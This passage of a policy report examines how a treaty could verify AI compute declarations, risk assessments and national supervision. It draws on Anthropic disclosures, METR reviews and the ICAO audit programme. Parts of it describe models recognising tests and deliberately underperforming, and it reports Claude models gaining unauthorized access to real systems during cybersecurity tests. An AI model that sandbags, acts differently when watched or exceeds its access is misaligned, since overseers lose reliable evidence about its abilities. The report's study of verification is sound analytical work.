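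Rules that depend on the purpose of a computation are the hardest to check. The European Commission does not count computation used for evaluations, exploratory research or failed experiments in generating data. Casper and colleagues would exclude computation used purely to reduce risk, but would require an itemized report with a justification that an auditor can examine. A log can show that 2,000 chips ran for a week, but somebody has to explain why they ran. A rule that counted all computation would not require this explanation, but it would discourage developers from testing their models for dangers.

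### Date, contents and arithmetic

Once the verifier knows that a report was due, it can check whether the report came in time. This is simple if the deadline runs from a public event. For example, anyone can compare the date of an SB 53 transparency report with the day the model went on sale. The deadline for an incident report runs from the day the developer discovered the incident, which only the developer may know. The EU deadline can run from the day a provider learns that a model will cross the threshold. Large training runs take planning, so the European Commission expects providers to estimate the total compute before pre-training starts. Proving that a notice was late may require budgets, chip reservations or emails that show when managers knew. A treaty would be easier to check if its deadlines ran from an event that someone else records, such as the first large job on a cloud company's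 machines.

Checking a report's contents usually means comparing them with a list of required items. An EU notice must give the estimated computation to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how the provider estimated it. SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An auditor with the right to see that text could later check whether the redactions hid an omission.

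The verifier can then check the figures against each other. The European Commission accepts either of the two estimates described earlier, one based on the model and one on the hardware, and a verifier can ask for the inputs to both. Suppose a provider reports 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP for a model with 200 billion parameters and 19 trillion training tokens. This matches the model-based estimate, since 6 × 200 billion × 19 trillion is about 2.3 × 10^25. But the provider also says that it used 20,000 H100s at 40 percent of their peak speed for 60 days. That would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 80 percent more than it reported.

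The discrepancy may have an innocent explanation. The chips may have achieved only 22 percent of their peak performance, the provider may have repeated work after breakdowns, or some of the time may have gone to evaluations, which the guidelines do not count. But the chips may also have trained something else that the provider did not report. The discrepancy does not prove a false statement, but the verifier can use it to decide what to ask next.

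Small discrepancies are weaker evidence of a false report, because the guidelines allow an error of 30 percent. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold but within the margin. The standard is also the provider's "best judgement", so to show a breach, a verifier has to examine how the provider made its estimate. However, all operations count equally under the guidelines, whatever their numerical precision, which removes one source of dispute.

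Consistency is weak evidence of truth, because a company that invents a token count can also invent matching numbers of chips and days. The test mainly catches mistakes and careless lies, and it forces the declaring party to commit to details that other people's records could contradict.

### Comparing the report with other records

Each kind of record can contradict a different part of an AI report.

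| Record | Usual holder | What it can contradict | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Seller, shipper, customs office | A claim to own too few chips for a large run | What the chips did, and whether the buyer resold them |
| Power bills | Electricity supplier | A claim that a data center was idle or partly empty | Which jobs used the power |
| Cloud invoices | Cloud company and its customer | A claim to have rented little or nothing, or only in certain months | The purpose of the job |
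| Job logs | Data center operator, often the developer itself | The declared start date, duration and number of chips | Whether the log is complete and its labels are honest |
| Staff interviews | Employees and former employees | The declared purpose of a job, or the date when managers learned something | Anything the person did not see or will not tell |

A record's level of detail matters as much as its type. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40 percent efficiency. At 700 watts per chip, that uses about 49 gigawatt-hours of electricity, excluding cooling, and at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $140 million. According to Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The run would be little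 more than 1 percent of that spending, so a quarterly total could not show whether it had taken place, but an invoice listing chips and dates for each data center might.

Financial records are still useful for checking broad claims, because companies prepare them for investors and auditors examine them. In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of the year. Most of that went to research and development, and an estimated less than a third went to serving customers. If Anthropic had declared to a treaty body that customers used most of its computing in those months, the filing would have cast serious doubt on the declaration. It would not have disproved it, because a share of spending can differ from a share of chip-hours.

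*Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) points out that the filing did not disclose how much Anthropic pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft individually, and that Anthropic had not filed its contracts to buy computing power from them. A verifier would need both the payment figures and the contracts to match a declaration against the suppliers' own accounts. The paper also notes that Anthropic's computing suppliers help to finance it and distribute its models. Such a supplier keeps separate books, but it has an interest in its customer's success, so its records are less independent than an electricity company's.

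Records of spending and computation can also fill gaps in each other. Casper and colleagues describe a developer that buys answers from another company's model to use as training data. The buyer may not know how many operations the answers took, but the invoice shows what it paid. They therefore recommend separate reporting thresholds for cost and computation, so that a project below one threshold may still exceed the other.

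People can explain what the records mean and may reveal that some are missing. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that the EU now has separate channels for complaints from the public, for companies that build on general-purpose models and for whistleblowers. The AI Office can also demand documents and, where necessary, access to a model. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. Incidents don't leave records like chip purchases or power bills, so the verifier depends heavily on victims and insiders if the developer keeps quiet.

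An auditor can test whether a developer's report is true by sampling entries from it and looking for the matching logs and invoices. The auditor can test whether the report left anything out by sampling jobs from a cloud company's logs and looking for each one in the report. Only the second test can find an unreported run, and only if the run used a data center whose logs the auditor has.

### Verified compute allocation disclosures

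In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on its own use of computing. It estimated that in the week of July 13–20, safety work took about 6 percent of the computing it used for AI research and development, and research driven by AI took about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company described computing as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give outside evaluators from several organizations access to its systems to monitor such figures, but the July figures are its own estimates.

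In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposed a procedure for making such numbers checkable. It calls the results verified compute allocation disclosures. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly any rule that slows AI development can be broken on computers that nobody monitors, so a verifier needs to know what all of a company's computing is for. An auditor would again have to establish correctness, meaning that the computing it can see follows the declared split, and completeness, meaning that there is no other computing.

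Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out the steps:

1. **Log every job.** The company keeps a database of all the computing it uses, measured in chip-hours. Each entry records the type of chip and the time. For research jobs it also records the person responsible, the code and data, and any other jobs that this one started. For jobs that run a finished model, it records which model ran, how much text it processed and, for work inside the company or for customers, whether the output goes into training.
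2. **Classify the jobs.** The company converts different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI classifiers and human reviewers then separate research that makes models more capable from other work. Research that improves both capability and safety counts as capabilities research. The company also estimates how much of its hardware stood idle.
3. **Publish the result.** Every two weeks, for example, the company publishes the split, its method, any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve and an estimate of the error. It also describes about 30 projects that it did not count as capabilities research, drawn at random in proportion to their computing.
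4. **Audit it.** A third party verifies the disclosure.

Their example of a disclosure looks like this.

| Use of computing | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results fed back into training | 2% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Including the 2 percent that returns to training, the total for capabilities is 66 percent. These numbers are invented to illustrate the sort of claim an auditor would have to test.

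If a tenth of the computing under "other research" really belonged under capabilities, the sample of 30 published descriptions would have a 96 percent chance of including some of it. If the share were 2 percent, the chance would be 45 percent. But the company publishes 26 samples a year, so if it kept misclassifying at that rate, at least one such project would almost certainly appear in them. Readers would still have to recognize it from the company's own description. The sample also tests only the 4 percent of computing in that category, so the auditor needs other evidence for the rest.

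Dean and Larsen do not think the basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that additional audit measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even then. If that means 6 percent of all the company's computing, the true figure for a declared 64 percent is between 58 and 70 percent. That is accurate enough to show where most of the computing goes, but less adequate for enforcing a limit. In their accompanying post, they consider capping capabilities research at 15 percent. A company that declared exactly 15 percent could then be using 21 percent, two-fifths more than the cap allows. The error is also larger than the other research in the example, which takes up only 4 percent.

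The estimate also describes a proposed audit, not one that companies have used. Job logs come from the company's own software, and David (in Somerville), who disclaims expertise, writes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that tools for independently checking what chips have computed are not ready to deploy. Until such tools are ready, an auditor has to rely more on access to the company's systems and staff.

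Dean and Larsen acknowledge that executives may deceive the auditor, or that employees may conspire without the leadership's knowledge. A company may also satisfy the measure while defeating its purpose, without explicitly lying. Dean and Larsen want companies to state outright that they are not doing this, and to publish where misreporting carries penalties, first under SB 53 and later in financial filings. They expect executives and boards who face liability to check the numbers more carefully. They also write that they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail", and Lifland rates his confidence in the general case as medium.

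Classification is the most persistent difficulty because honest people can disagree about it. For example, an experiment meant to make a model follow instructions more reliably may improve both its safety and its usefulness. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundary is too fuzzy for any definition to capture exactly the work that advances capabilities. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let real capabilities research escape. They also want a rule that experts would apply in the same way, even when they disagree about whether a project is useful. Such a rule makes auditing easier because the auditor has to decide only whether a project fits a written category, not what it will eventually contribute. The simplest rule would count everything a company does as capabilities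 work. That would leave nothing to dispute, but companies could no longer meet a limit by moving computing power to safety research or to serving customers.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing audits before companies make structured, standardized statements about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. A company's report of how it split its computing between safety research and other uses is such a statement, once the categories are fixed. But confirming how much computing went to safety research does not test whether the research made any model safer.

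## Judging whether a required risk assessment was done well

If a treaty requires developers to assess a model's risks before deploying it, a registry can show that a developer filed its assessment on time, and an audit can show that the figures in it are true. But an assessment can pass both checks and still be poor, because the developer may have tested the wrong model, set easy tests or drawn a reassuring conclusion from weak results.

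A reviewer has five questions to answer, and most of them require deeper access than a registry or an auditor of accounts would have.

| Question | Evidence | Access the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer make an assessment? | A dated report, and test records older than the decision to deploy | The filed report and some internal records |
| Did it follow its stated method? | The written method in force at the time, complete test logs, records of exceptions | Unredacted documents, raw logs, interviews with staff |
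| Did it test the model it deployed? | Digital fingerprints of the model and its settings, at testing and at deployment | The systems used for testing and deployment |
| Were the tests hard enough to bring out what the model can do? | Prompts, tools, number of attempts, scores of human experts | The model itself, including a version without safeguards |
| Does the conclusion follow? | All the results, favorable or not, and the reasoning built on them | The unredacted report and evidence from outside the company |

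Inspectors can mostly tell from dates whether an assessment took place. If the test records were created after the decision to deploy, the assessment cannot have informed that decision, whatever the date on the report.

A reviewer needs the raw records to check whether a developer followed its method, because a summary omits whatever its writers overlooked. On July 30, 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed some transcripts, which the company discovered in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about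 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

### The tested model and the deployed model

A deployed system consists of a model's parameters plus the instructions, filters and tools that the developer puts around them. Any of these can change quickly. For example, a developer could test a chatbot without web access and switch on web search a week later. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this configuration drift. They also warn of portfolio blindness, in which auditors examine a well-behaved public product while the developer's staff use a riskier model that no outsider has seen.

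A verifier working for a rival government cannot take the developer's word about which model is being tested, as a friendly auditor might. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how such a verifier could authenticate test results without assuming that the developer is honest, though the developer would have to participate.

The verifier first identifies the model by its hash, a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing a single parameter changes the hash, so matching hashes at testing and at deployment show that the parameters are the same. The verifier also needs hashes of the instructions, filters and tools. To link the model to a declared training run, the verifier can repeat the last part of the run and check whether the result has the same hash as the tested model. However, developers update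 their models often, and different hashes don't show how much two models differ. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest tamper-resistant records of every change, which could show that the deployed model differs only slightly from the tested one.

The developer also wants to keep its parameters secret during the tests, and the verifier its questions, since a developer that knew them could train the model to pass. They could run the tests in a data center that both trust, although the verifier would still have to check that the developer had brought the right model. Another option is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. The chip can also compute the model's hash and sign it, which ties the results to one model.

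If the developer has already run the tests alone, the verifier can repeat a sample. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a repeated attempt may end differently even when the developer reported honestly, and the verifier has to compare success rates. Suppose the developer reports no successes in 1,000 attempts, and the verifier gets 3 successes in 50. Even if the true success rate were 0.3 percent, about the highest that fits the developer's result, the chance of 3 or more successes would be about 1 in 2,000. The verifier would have good reason to think that the report was false or that the two sides had tested different systems. But a small sample reveals only large discrepancies. If the model's true success rate is 2 percent, the verifier has a 36 percent chance of seeing no success in 50 attempts.

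When Scher and Thiergart wrote, rival governments could not yet rely on the protected hardware. The pair estimated that it would be one to four years before such hardware could be used to prove that the model tested was the same one that was trained and deployed. Nvidia's version for the H100 then worked on only one chip at a time, and Nvidia had not designed it to withstand advanced physical attacks. Brundage and colleagues mention a later trial of protected evaluations on H100s, involving Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but it covered only small, non-commercial systems.

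Simpler checks are available now. If a model is on sale, a verifier can buy access and repeat the tests on the public version. For an unreleased model, inspectors with access to the code could run the tests alongside the developer's staff, though this could expose the developer's secrets. Intelligence agencies might also notice that a country was using far more capable models than it had submitted for testing. Scher and Thiergart think such use would be hardest to detect in AI research and cyber operations, two of the uses that would worry other governments most.

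### What fifty failures prove

Suppose the verifier has established that the results are authentic. The model tried 50 times to carry out a dangerous task, such as breaking into a well-defended test network, and failed every time. If the chance of success is p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of 50 failures is (1 − p)^50. This falls to 5 percent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058.

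If a model fails a task 50 times in a row, the 95 percent upper bound on its success rate is about 6 percent per attempt, because a higher rate would produce 50 straight failures less than 5 percent of the time. An assessor who wrote "the model cannot perform this task" would be claiming much more than this evidence supports.

The bound on the success rate matters because an attacker can try more than once. With a success rate of 5.8 percent, 20 attempts have a 70 percent chance of producing at least one success. As with sampling for rare false items in a declaration, lowering the bound to 1 percent takes about 300 attempts with no successes, and lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000. That many attempts is practical for a short question but requires a lot of computation for a task that takes a model many hours.

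The bound also applies only to the prompts and tools that the developer used. Evaluators try to get a model to perform at its best, which they call elicitation. Clearer instructions, better software tools, more time or extra training on similar tasks could each raise the success rate, and a reviewer can't infer from the 50 failures how far. The attempts may not be independent either. If a faulty network connection made the task impossible, 50 attempts provide no more evidence than one. If the model refused every time, the result is evidence about its safeguards rather than its ability. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to test versions without safeguards because a reviewer needs to know what could happen if the safeguards failed.

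The format of a test can also hide what a model can do. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's report on o3. On a practical virology test that asked for one correct answer from a list, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent. SecureBio, which developed the test, later gave both models a harder version that required them to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent while o1 scored 35 percent.

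Readers also need something to compare a score with. In its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind compared the model's scores on six chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts. The model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one of the six tests. Google's figures were accurate, but readers could not tell from them that the model performed at about the level of an expert.

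A reviewer can learn a lot about elicitation from the developer's logs. For example, if the success rate was still rising when the developer stopped giving the model more time, the tests did not find the model's limit. The best check is for reviewers to test the model on the same task with their own prompts and tools. A single success would disprove a claim that the model cannot do the task. If the model fails again, that adds confidence in the claim only to the extent that the reviewers were skilled and tried something different from the developer.

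### Models that recognize tests

All of this assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as it would in use. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would, or it may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

Suppose the model recognizes 80 percent of the 50 failed attempts as tests and fails those deliberately. Only about 10 attempts then provide information about its ability, and the upper bound on its success rate rises from 6 percent to 26 percent. If it recognizes every test and fails deliberately, the 50 failures put no upper bound on its success rate. The reviewer usually doesn't know what share of the tests the model recognized, so they can't correct the figure.

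A model's ability to recognize that it is being tested is an even more direct problem for tests of behavior, such as whether the model will deceive its users. A developer can sometimes bring out a hidden ability by training the model further on the task, because a model that has the ability tends to recover it quickly. There is no equivalent way to find out what a model would do if it thought nobody was watching. Evaluators can count how often the model writes in its reasoning that it suspects a test, but it may recognize a test without writing that it has.

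Developers themselves treat this as an open problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes and may have stronger hidden abilities. The report's main argument relies partly on the company's alignment assessment, which examines whether a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The more often models recognized the tests in that assessment, the weaker the evidence from its good results would be.

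Anthropic's four security incidents suggest that a model can also be wrong about whether its surroundings are real. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet, and they gained access to real systems. A reviewer therefore can't assume that models always behave better in tests than in use. A model that believes it is being tested may do things it would avoid if it thought the consequences were real, and it may do them in the real world.

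Reviewers can partly work around the problem by examining records of real use, in which the model has less reason to suspect a test. These records usually accumulate after deployment, too late for an assessment that a treaty requires beforehand. Studying the model's internal computations may reveal that it recognizes a test even when its text does not show this. Scher and Thiergart were pessimistic about a full solution, and thought it might be impossible to prove that tests had revealed everything a sufficiently advanced model could do.

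### Reporting standards and assurance levels

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, released in July 2025, sets requirements for model reports. Developers may follow the code or show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, called the code's safety and security chapter the clearest statement to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models.

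A company that signs this chapter must send the AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk. It must justify its decision to proceed and describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It must also give all relevant test results and explain how it ran and scored the tests, how it elicited the model's abilities and, where applicable, how the scores compare with those of people. The report has to include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. These samples may be the most useful part of the report for a reviewer, who can see from them whether a "failure" was a refusal, a broken tool or a real lack of skill.

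The Code also requires tests to be valid and reproducible, and developers to minimize the risk that a model deceives its testers. But it sets no minimum number of attempts or hours of elicitation, so whether a developer did enough is a matter of judgment, as with other obligations of conduct.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by Tegan McCaslin and colleagues, is a more detailed checklist for reports on chemical and biological tests. It has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. Reed and colleagues applied it to reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in spring 2025, before the checklist existed. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's met at most 5 of 19.

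For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one of the three companies' reports met the criterion at least partly, so the companies could improve a lot by copying each other. No report met the other seven. For example, none included a sample question, described the elicitation fully or specified which results would have proved its conclusion wrong. The scores involve some subjective judgment, and McCaslin helped to write both the checklist and the assessment. To limit bias, two of the researchers scored most tests independently, and all three invited the companies to object. Even a high score would show only that a developer had described its tests well, because a clear account of an easy test can meet most of the criteria.

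Brundage and colleagues grade the reviewer's work instead. They define four AI Assurance Levels, which state how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | Length of audit | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests, obvious gaps between policy and documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
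| 2, moderate | Months | Selective reporting of good results, departures from policy in the areas examined | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Most concealment, large undisclosed runs | Tampered monitoring equipment, collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

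At level 1, auditors mostly accept what the company tells them. At level 2, they repeat some of the company's own tests, interview staff and check that the tested model matches the deployed one. At level 3, they can examine any system or decision. Level 4 is meant for agreements between rivals and includes unannounced inspections and several audit teams that work independently of each other.

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged that only level 1 was achievable immediately and that level 2 could follow by mid-year if companies and auditors invested in it. They thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible in early and late 2027 respectively, but only with large investments. They described their cost estimates as very uncertain. Some contributors work at METR and other organizations that carry out such assessments, so they have an interest in demand for audits. Even so, on their timetable,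 a treaty signed today would have to rely on a weaker form of review than they think rivals need.

A company could also block a review by withholding access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company does this without a good reason, as financial auditors do. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation. A verifier could then prove a breach by showing that the company refused a request, without knowing what it withheld.

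### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic argues in its published risk reports that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of these reports. In its first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR examined the claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could judge what the public version left out.

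The clearest example of grading is from spring 2026, when METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research and development, and that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was therefore very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) grades each important claim separately on the clarity of the evidence, the quality of the reasoning and METR's agreement with it.

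Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The model already did too well on most of the company's automated tests for them to rule anything out. The crucial survey question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest probability employees could choose was "less than 50 percent", so someone who put the chance at 40 percent, which is not a very low risk, would have given the same answer as someone who put it at zero.

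Five employees at first gave other answers. After contacting them, Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR could discover the missing answer only because Anthropic had described the follow-up conversations in private correspondence. METR then prepared an updated review without the objection, because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

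METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR thought that Anthropic's evidence alone was inadequate and that, without the outside evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of that review. It had the same right over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote for METR using only the company's internal report from August. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during its checks. However, readers cannot know whether a harsher review would have been published. A treaty would have to take this power away from the developer.

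The terms have since improved. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It also wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine. This access goes beyond what level 1 requires, but a level 3 audit also involves years of continuous monitoring and the authority to look into anything.

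METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, drew on much more private data than the spring review. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, this time for models as of July 15, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

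*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR used figures in the private version to calculate a value of 1.97 for one leading indicator. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate but left out how close it was to 2. If a treaty imposed new duties at a factor of 2, other governments would need to know how close the estimate was to that threshold and how uncertain it was.

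Commercial secrecy therefore limits what a published review can prove. Foreign governments would have to trust METR's judgment or place their own experts on the team, and a developer that redacts information to protect it from competitors would have even stronger reasons to keep it from a rival state. The reviews so far are also voluntary, and most of those described here concern one company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), however, describes a pilot that began in February 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In that pilot, METR made its own assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies, instead of evaluating a company's own argument.

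### Whether to judge the process or the conclusion

A treaty body has to decide what counts as a breach. It could judge whether a developer carried out the required steps competently, or whether the developer was right that its model was safe.

METR's spring review shows why it matters whether a risk assessment is judged on its process or its conclusion. Anthropic would have done badly on process, although METR believed the company's model was safe in this respect. If only the conclusion counted, Anthropic would have passed with a survey that could not distinguish a negligible risk from a 40 percent chance and could have cleared a more dangerous model a year later. The pulp mills case ended in a similar split between procedure and substance.

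The main argument for judging the process is that rival governments can agree on it. They can establish whether a developer made 300 attempts with the agreed tools even if they disagree about what the model might do next year. They cannot yet agree on conclusions in the same way, because the science of evaluation is not advanced enough. METR reported in November that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. If researchers with this much access cannot settle what the evidence means, governments with opposing interests are unlikely to do so.

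A developer can complete every step on a checklist and still miss the danger. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become a checkbox exercise that falls behind changes in the industry. They want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria instead of confirming the ones a company selected. This would produce better assessments but give auditors more discretion, and a government accused of a breach would dispute how they had used it.

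Readers may also remember only a review's conclusion. In a heading, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summed up METR's October review as questioning the company's methods but affirming that the risk was low. A government that wanted to avoid a dispute could quote only the second half of such a summary.

For a treaty between rivals, the case for basing breaches on how the assessment was done is stronger, provided the process involves more than paperwork. The treaty could require authentic results, a minimum effort to elicit the model's capabilities, tests by an outside team and disclosure of every result. Reviewers could separately publish their opinion of the developer's conclusion. Other governments would then learn if a model looked dangerous, but the developer would not be in breach merely because experts disagreed with its conclusion.

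Developers can also make part of their conclusion checkable by committing, before the tests, to how they will interpret the results. For example, a developer could register that it will treat a model as capable of a dangerous task if it succeeds at least twice in 300 attempts. A reviewer would then only have to count the successes and check whether the developer kept its commitment. None of the three reports from spring 2025 specified such a condition. Under the EU's Code, developers are asked to state when their justification would no longer hold, which is a step in this direction, but they choose the conditions themselves. The parties to a treaty would need to agree on the conditions in advance, because developers could otherwise choose ones that no test result was likely to meet.

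## Checking that a state supervises its own AI companies

Companies train most of the largest AI models, but a treaty binds only the states that accept it, so each government has to turn the rules into domestic law and make its companies obey that law. A government that wants the benefits of a treaty without the burden could pass the law, set up an agency to enforce it and never send an inspector to a data center. It could still file the same legal text with the treaty body as a government that regularly enforces its law.

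An international body could inspect the companies itself, but it would need a large staff, and governments would have to let foreign inspectors into their leading developers. It could instead examine the national regulator, which should already have visited the companies. States check each other's supervision of airlines and banks this way.

### Due diligence

International judges have explained what a state owes others when a private company does dangerous work. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company that wants to mine the seabed beyond national waters needs a state to sponsor it, and the sponsor must ensure that the company follows the rules. In the advisory opinion *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) explained that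 the sponsor must use adequate means and make its best possible efforts to secure compliance. The sponsor does not have to guarantee that the company will comply, so this is an obligation of conduct.

A company can therefore break the rules while its government complies with the treaty, and a government that never adopted the necessary measures can be in breach even if all its companies follow them. The sponsoring state is liable for damage only if it failed in its own duty and that failure caused the damage.

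The chamber required the state to adopt laws, regulations and administrative measures, which may include active supervision of the company. A contract between the state and the company is not enough, partly because other states would find it hard to verify from public sources. The same objection applies to voluntary agreements under which AI developers let government institutes test their models. The state must also keep its measures under review, because new knowledge can make them inadequate. The standard is stricter for riskier activities, so a state must do more when it sponsors mineral extraction than when it sponsors exploration.

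In July 2025, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) applied the same standard to greenhouse gas emissions. It held that states must have legislation, administrative procedures and a means of enforcement, and must be vigilant in making the system work. The rules must cover public and private operators. The more probable and serious the harm, the more a state must do. States with greater resources must do more than others, although limited means do not excuse undue delay. If a readily available technology can address a risk, the ICJ expects states to use it. By the same reasoning, a government that ignored a cheap and reliable way of metering computation would find it harder to claim to have been diligent.

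Neither opinion is binding, but Chatham House's *The ICJ’s climate ruling* (2025) describes the climate opinion as an authoritative interpretation of the law. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that a state's failure to regulate emissions may itself be a wrongful act under that opinion. Both opinions concern the environment, so states should write the standard into an AI treaty rather than rely on a court to extend it to AI.

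The parties would also have to agree on how serious the risk is. The ICJ based its demand for a stringent standard on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which it treated as the best available science. AI has no equally accepted authority on how dangerous a new model is, and a government that thinks the danger is small will consider a small effort diligent. A treaty could avoid this dispute by tying supervision to something countable, for example by requiring yearly inspections of data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents and monthly inspections of those with more than 100,000.

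Under a standard that varies with a state's means, a court might also excuse thin supervision of a very large data center. A small state may host one for a foreign company and have only a handful of officials to watch it, but the chips there are as powerful as anywhere else. The treaty would need to set a minimum level of supervision for every host state.

### How the UN aviation agency audits states

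The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, launched its audits of states' safety oversight in 1999. Its auditors examine whether each state's own authorities can license and inspect airlines, and do not certify the airlines themselves. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* describes the method and gives results up to the end of 2024.

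ICAO chooses which states to visit partly by risk, taking account of earlier results, the amount of air traffic and progress in correcting known defects. The auditors work through a standard list of questions, of which there were 790 in the period covered by the report. Each question belongs to one of eight elements of supervision. The auditors mark each applicable question as satisfactory or not, and the state's score is

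effective implementation = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100.

If the auditors cannot obtain enough evidence that the state complies, they record a finding against it. The state must then correct the defect, and ICAO checks the evidence before closing the finding. ICAO can check new laws and written procedures from its headquarters, but must visit the country to verify most practices. ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* lets anyone look up a state's scores and compare them with the world average.

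| Element of supervision | Average score, 2014 | Average score, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| Authorities and their functions | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| Guidance, tools and safety information | 63.8% | 71.7% |
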